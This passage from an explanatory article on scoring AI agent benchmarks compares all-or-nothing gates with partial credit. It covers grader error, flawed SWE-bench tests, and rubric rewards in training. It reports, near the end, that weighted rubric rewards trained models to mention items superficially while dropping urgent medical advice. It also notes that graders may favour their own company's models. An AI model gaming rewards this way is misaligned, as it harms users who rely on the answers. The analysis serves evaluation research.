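Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate model graders with software engineers. The engineers judged individual criteria on attempts at 14 tasks and chose the better of two attempts at the same task. On five of the tasks, a second engineer repeated the work without seeing the first engineer's labels. The published figures come from those five tasks and show agreement with the first engineer:

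| | Agreement on 293 verdicts | 95% interval | Same preferred attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 78–92% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 79–90% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 80–91% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 78–93% | 9 of 15 |

GPT-6 Astra did no worse than the others on individual criteria, but it matched the engineer's preferred attempt least often. Its errors may have fallen on more important criteria, but 15 pairs are too few to tell. The 95% interval for 9 of 15 is 32% to 84%.

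The 15% disagreement is very unlikely to be b, the rate of independent false fails at every gate. If it were, the rule would reject 63% of good attempts and a perfect agent would score about 37%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2%.

The disagreements include both false passes and false fails, and the study doesn't report how many were false fails. Some may not affect the result, such as those between partial and fail, which both count as a miss at a gate. The 293 verdicts cover criteria of every severity, but only 29% of the benchmark's criteria are gates. The first engineer can also be wrong, so a disagreement isn't necessarily the model's error.

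Agreement may also be higher than it would be between fully independent graders, because when all the model graders gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it. The table doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, the grader that produces the leaderboard. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison that included the human labels, and judged it to be as good as more expensive graders.

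To measure the false-fail rate for whole attempts, engineers would judge every gate on a set of attempts without seeing any model's verdict. The evaluator would then calculate the share of attempts passed by the engineers that GPT-6 Sol rejected. This would capture the effect of related errors without having to model them.

Even a small bias at each gate could change the order of models with close scores. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, and two of the models it grades come from OpenAI, and model graders sometimes favour their own outputs. Suppose its false-fail rate were 4% per gate for OpenAI's models and 5% for the others. An OpenAI model and a model from another company that should each pass 45% of attempts would then score about 34.9% and 32.7%. That difference is larger than the 1.7 points between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but far too small to explain the lead of the top three models,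 all from Anthropic.

### Tests that reject correct code

Grading with tests avoids misread transcripts, but the tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported.

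The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The description mentions one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that follows the description exactly can fail.

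The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the other 362 tasks weren't audited. Three experts had already reviewed each task when OpenAI created this version of the benchmark, so even careful screening missed many faults.

Models can still pass flawed tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only nine tasks when it later scored 98.2%, so it must have passed at least 73 of the 82 flawed ones. One possible explanation is that models have seen the original solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it. An overly strict gate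 can therefore favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that writes a different, equally good fix.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

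The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some of these tasks have tests that cover too little, so they let incomplete work pass rather than reject valid solutions. This was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The rest of these tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which can cause false fails. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken.

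### Evidence from examinations

Exams for people have the same problem, because a student can fail a test through bad luck. Nobody knows exactly who deserved to pass a real exam, so Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, simulated students with known true scores, added measurement error and compared the resulting decisions with the correct ones.

The simulation used grades from 821 first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. It covered 144 combinations of conditions, with 500 sets of 2,000 simulated students for each. The conditions varied the number of tests (8 or 12), their reliability, the correlation between them and the number of retakes. The grades run from 1 to 10. Averaged over all conditions, the results for five of the 15 rules were:

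| Rule | Deserving students rejected | Undeserving students accepted | All students misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Average of at least 5.5, no grade below 4 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| Every grade at least 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
| Every grade at least 6.5 | 42% | 7% | 10% |

Conjunctive rules reject many more deserving students than compensatory rules do, but accept far fewer undeserving ones. The pass mark determines which kind makes fewer mistakes overall. At 5.5, most students' true average is high enough to pass, so the compensatory rule makes few mistakes because it rarely rejects them. At 6.5, few students deserve to pass every test, so the conjunctive rule makes few mistakes by rejecting nearly everyone, but only 44% of the students it passes deserve to pass.

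These comparisons count students as deserving if their true scores satisfy the rule being tested, so each rule has its own definition of success. The results show how accurately each rule applies its own standard, but not which standard is right.

When students must score at least 5.5 on every test, the share of deserving students rejected changes as the formula would suggest. It rises from 28% with eight tests to 35% with twelve, though independent errors at a constant rate would have raised it to 39%. It falls from 43% with the least reliable tests to 20% with the most reliable, and from 41% to 24% as the tests become more closely correlated.

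McBee, Peters and Waterman's study of gifted programmes also found that unreliable and weakly correlated tests led to more errors. According to Yocarini, false negatives were relatively more common than false positives in that study, under a rule that combined "and" with "or".

One weak gate can cause most of the errors in the final result. Many schools test pupils for gifted programmes only if someone nominates them first, so a pupil has to pass both the nomination and the test. A better test would not identify gifted pupils who are never nominated. McBee, Peters and Miller found in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification* that, under common conditions, such a system can easily miss more than 60% of gifted pupils.

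### Clinical trials with two required outcomes

Some clinical trials have co-primary endpoints, which means a drug must show a benefit on every one of them, such as both memory and daily functioning, for the trial to succeed. Power is the chance of detecting a real benefit. If two endpoints are independent and each has 90% power, the trial as a whole has 81% power. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the same calculation for two endpoints with 80% power each, which leaves the trial with 64%.

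Researchers can compensate by enrolling more patients. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives an example in which a trial with 80% overall power needs 64 patients per group for one primary endpoint and 83 for two co-primary endpoints.

Co-primary endpoints need no correction for false positives, as *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* notes. Suppose the test for each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit that doesn't exist. A drug that works on only one endpoint can succeed only through a false positive on the other, so its chance of success is at most 2.5%.

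When a trial needs success on only one of several endpoints, false passes add up instead of false fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives figures for this in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). If the drug is useless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. The first formula also applies here, with the false-pass rate in place of the false-fail rate.

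Averaging the evidence across endpoints avoids the loss of power. Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, used simulated trials with 32 patients to compare averaging with the co-primary rule, which requires success on every endpoint. In one scenario, where each of two endpoints had 72% power and their correlation was 0.4, the co-primary rule gave 56% power and averaging gave 85%. However, averaging can favour a drug that works on only one endpoint, which the co-primary rule is designed to prevent.

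Dickson and colleagues argue that the co-primary rule is unfairly strict, because a drug with no effect on either endpoint would pass both tests far less than 2.5% of the time. If the correlation between the endpoints were 0.3, researchers could relax the two-sided significance level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.219 and keep that drug's chance of success at 2.5%. But a drug with a very strong effect on one endpoint and none on the other would then succeed about 11% of the time. Similarly, if an agent benchmark relaxed every gate, worthless attempts would still rarely pass, but attempts with a single serious fault would pass more often.

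Adding tasks to a benchmark makes the score more precise, but each verdict remains as error-prone as before, so a perfect agent's expected score stays at 73%. In a clinical trial, by contrast, adding patients makes the result for each endpoint more accurate.

### Reducing the errors

Removing gates is the simplest remedy. With 5% false fails per gate, going from 6.2 gates to three would reduce the share of good attempts rejected from 27% to 14%. The evaluator has to weigh this against the bad attempts that each gate catches. Let G be the share of attempts that are good and pass every other gate, and B the share that pass every other gate but deserve to fail this one. If false passes and false fails are equally harmful, the gate reduces errors only when

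(1 − a) × B > b × G

With both error rates at 5% and G at 50%, B must be above 2.6%. If a gate catches only attempts that already fail another gate, B is zero and the gate can only add false fails.

Repeated grading also helps, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines the grades. Suppose a grader assesses each attempt three times, with independent 5% false fails at each of 6.2 gates:

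| How the evaluator combines the three grades | Good attempts rejected |
|---|---|
| Average the three overall verdicts | 27% |
| Take the majority of the three overall verdicts | 18% |
| Take the majority at each gate, then apply the rule | 4% |

The last method works best because it corrects errors before they can fail the whole attempt. None of the three helps if the grader makes the same mistake every time, for example because the criterion itself is wrong. A different grader or a human reviewer might then catch the error.

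sudo L7 originally graded one attempt three times, but Heiner and colleagues now grade three attempts once each. The new method gives more information about how much an agent's work varies between runs, but each verdict now depends on a single reading.

Regrading only the failed gates and accepting a pass from the second reading takes less work. If the errors are independent, this reduces the share of good attempts rejected from 27% to 1.5%. But bad attempts also get a second chance, so the pass rate of those that deserve to fail one gate rises from 3.8% to 9.6%. Retakes had a similar effect in Yocarini's simulation. When students needed at least 5.5 on every test, letting them retake failed tests reduced the share of deserving students rejected from 55% to 24%, but raised the share of undeserving students accepted from 5% to 31%. Regrading some of the passes as well would show how many of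 them were false.

When a gate uses a numerical score, its threshold should allow for measurement error. Suppose the standard is a true score of 0.80 and measured scores vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 0.05. Work with a true score of 0.85 would fail 16% of the time at a threshold of 0.80, but only 2% of the time at 0.75. However, the lower threshold would also raise the pass rate for work with a true score of 0.75 from 16% to 50%. Yocarini cites a related 1962 result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that even if success requires a minimum level on each of two tests, applying a separate cut-off to each measured score isn't the most accurate way to decide who has reached it.

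Before using a gate, an evaluator can check that it accepts a reference solution. This check catches broken test environments and impossible requirements, but it can miss overly strict tests. For example, the reference solution to the `get_annotation` task in SWE-bench passes because it comes from the same code change as the tests and contains the function name they import.

A better check uses correct solutions from people who haven't seen the tests. If a task's gates reject 30% of valid approaches, one correct solution has a 70% chance of passing and hiding the problem, but five independent solutions have only a 17% chance of all passing. The same method can measure the false-fail rate of a whole benchmark. If 30 independently written correct solutions to randomly chosen tasks all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the gates reject no more than about 10% of such solutions.

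## When does partial credit measure more than pass or fail?

Partial credit measures more than pass or fail when failed attempts differ in how many criteria they meet, and on hard benchmarks most attempts fail. Suppose one agent meets one of a task's ten criteria and another meets nine. A conjunctive rule gives both attempts zero, while a compensatory rule with equal weights gives them 10% and 90%. In APEX-Agents, for example, every agent's average share of criteria met was well above its pass rate.

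Partial credit also suits criteria that people will trade against each other. A traveller may accept a longer journey for a lower fare, and the reader of a market report may prefer broad coverage with a few gaps to a full account of only two companies. Making any one of these qualities a requirement for passing would reject work that the user would be happy with.

### Weighted rubrics

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted rubric to grade agents that search the web and write reports. The 203 tasks, in Chinese and English, include comparing companies and finding government data. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. A judge model marks each criterion as pass or fail. A task's score is the weighted share of criteria met, which is Bank-World's formula without the gate.

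The experts also labelled each criterion "must have" or "nice to have". The judge receives the label, but the formula doesn't use it, so a report can miss a must-have criterion and still score well.

GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%, and the other ten agents score between 34.7% and 49.7%. Requiring every criterion would probably distinguish them much less well. If GPT-5.6 Sol met each of 20 criteria independently 63.4% of the time, it would meet all of them on about one task in 9,000. The true rate would be higher, because successes cluster on easier tasks, but scores would probably still be too close to zero to show most of the differences.

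Grading errors also distort the weighted score less than a pass-or-fail result. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' verdicts on about 84% of 402 criteria. If it wrongly failed 16% of the criteria that a report met, a perfect report would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time, but its weighted score would average about 84%. If the judge's error rates were the same for every agent, the agents' expected weighted scores would stay in the right order.

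People who ranked reports on 30 of the tasks put seven agents in nearly the same order as the weighted scores did (rank correlation 0.89). This supports the weighted score as a measure of overall quality, but seven agents are too few to show that it works better than other scoring rules.

### Choosing better weights

Weighting all criteria equally can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. One answer says Paris. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because the style criteria count as much as naming the correct city.

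Their method derives the weights from comparisons. A model looks at two criteria at a time and says which matters more for the user's request. It sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as equal if the two answers disagree. Otherwise the more important criterion should weigh α times as much as the other, where α is a fixed number such as 3. The program puts these ratios in a matrix A and solves

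A w = λ w

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A and w is the list of weights, scaled to add up to 1. If the comparisons are consistent, the weights reproduce every ratio exactly. If they are too inconsistent, for example because the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

In a simplified version of the Paris example, with one criterion for the city and two for style, α = 3 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer then scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 under equal weights.

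Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks made of pairs of answers, where a label shows which answer is better. The criteria and verdicts were the same for every method:

| Correct choices | Equal weights | Weights set directly by a model | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
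| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

The comparisons improve on equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the improvement. Most of the errors remain even with this tuning, so they must come mainly from the criteria, the verdicts or the labels.

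### Steady progress that looks sudden

An all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look like a leap. With ten independent gates, the joint pass rate is the tenth power of the pass rate at each gate:

| Pass rate at each gate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

With ten gates, raising the pass rate at each from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the joint rate, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. The larger increase matters to someone who needs all ten gates passed, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability appeared suddenly. Anyone who tracked only the joint rate would have had little warning of the increase.

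Researchers have debated the same effect in language models generally. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of metric could explain these jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Exact match is a metric of the first kind. It counts an answer only if every token is right, just as a conjunctive rule passes an agent only if it clears every gate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the argument this way.

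But the metric doesn't explain every jump. The 2022 paper had already tried metrics with partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

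*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is a continuous version of requiring every token to be right. Models trained to add numbers still fell into two clusters on this measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met their threshold for one.

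A practical check for an agent benchmark is to plot the pass rate for each gate alongside the joint pass rate. If the individual rates rise steadily while the joint rate jumps, the requirement to pass every gate at once probably caused the jump.

### Pass or fail as a training reward

Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

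advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each of G answers passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of answers sampled in groups of eight, with a 10% pass rate. In 43% of groups, all eight answers fail, so the group provides no training signal. If an answer must meet ten independent criteria and the model meets each one half the time, the figure is 99%. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training than pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress.

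How well partial credit works depends heavily on how the reward turns criteria into credit. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with several rewards in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). Accuracy on 500 held-out heart questions rose from 36.2% before training to 39.6% with a weighted sum, and to 50.2% with a partial-credit reward that gives a bonus for doing well on longer rubrics.

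In programming, partial credit can work worse than pass or fail as a training reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, rewarded a model for the share of tests its code passed. Fewer groups of programs had identical rewards, but the trained model solved fewer problems than one trained on pass or fail. They attribute this to easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests already had pass rates above 80% for the model's code. A program could therefore beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests without any progress on the hard ones. They propose giving more weight to rarely passed tests, less weight to tests that resemble many others in difficulty, and a separate reward for passing the whole set.

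He, Li and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for the strict reward in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and measured how often it met every criterion. The rate rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with an all-or-nothing reward and to 53.6% with a reward for the share of criteria met. The conditions favoured the strict reward, because it matched the benchmark's own pass rule and the model already passed about half the time. At that pass rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would have identical rewards if all prompts were equally hard.

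The advantage didn't hold for instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, where the partial-credit reward scored 64.4% and the other reward scored 56.4%. He and colleagues report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but its three category scores average only 52.8%. If the category scores are right, the mix did worse than either reward alone.

### A high score with a fatal flaw

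The main objection to averaging is that it can rank an attempt with a fatal flaw above a modest but sound one. Suppose a user describes chest pain that has spread to one arm, and two agents reply:

| Criterion | Weight | Essential? | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Gives no unsafe advice about medicines | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
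| Lists other warning signs | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Explains possible causes | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests questions for the doctor | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Weighted score | | | 70% | 50% |
| Passes both essential criteria | | | no | yes |

The weighted score puts A first, although A leaves out the one thing that might save the user's life. With the two essential criteria as gates, B passes and A fails. (Requiring all five criteria would fail both.)

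A larger weight could also put B first, but the ambulance criterion would need a weight above 5, because A earns five points that B doesn't. Each additional optional criterion that only A meets would raise that threshold. To guarantee the right order, a weight has to exceed all the other weights combined, and only one criterion in a rubric can have such a weight. Gates are simpler when a task has two or more essential criteria.

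Training can push a model towards answers like A. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) first tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the weighted reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The study then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on different versions of the reward. It measured coverage, which is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria written by physicians:

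| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of single criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Everything in one all-or-nothing gate | 36.9 | 33.5 |

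The veto is a sentence naming a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the group. The clearest comparison is between scoring the criteria as a weighted sum and scoring them in groups, because their wording didn't change. Grouping raised appropriateness by 8.9 points and coverage by 1.7.

Groups with partial credit, groups without it, and a single overall score all did about equally well, so the results don't show that hard gates are better than partial credit. With one gate for everything, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards, which may explain the slightly lower coverage.

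Every trained model also remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss under its own method to credit from one group still making up for failure in another. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single gate has no other groups and ended at the same level. A language model scored both measures, so the figures also depend on how that model rates medical answers.

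*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines a gate with partial credit. It calculates a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Models trained this way averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The method also changed several other things, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the gate.

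*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto, so one confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the answer and all positive criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts the credit for each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. Under such a rule, an explanation of a calculation could lose credit if the calculation was wrong.

### Choosing a rule and publishing both

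Requiring every criterion to pass makes most sense when someone will use the result without checking it and a single fault would make it worthless. This rule also needs accurate graders and models that pass reasonably often. Partial credit is more useful when a person will finish or correct the work, when no single criterion is essential, or when nearly every attempt fails. The mixed form suits tasks with a few essential criteria and many desirable ones.

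Benchmarks can publish both partial-credit and pass-or-fail scores without grading anything twice, because both come from the same verdicts. APEX-Agents does this, and EurekaBench reports prediction and insight separately alongside its conditioned score. LifeSearch could add the share of reports that meet every must-have criterion, since its experts have already labelled those criteria.

If an agent's average score rises while its joint pass rate stays flat, it may be getting closer to complete solutions, or it may be meeting more of the easy criteria while still failing the same essential one. The pass rate for each criterion would show which is happening.
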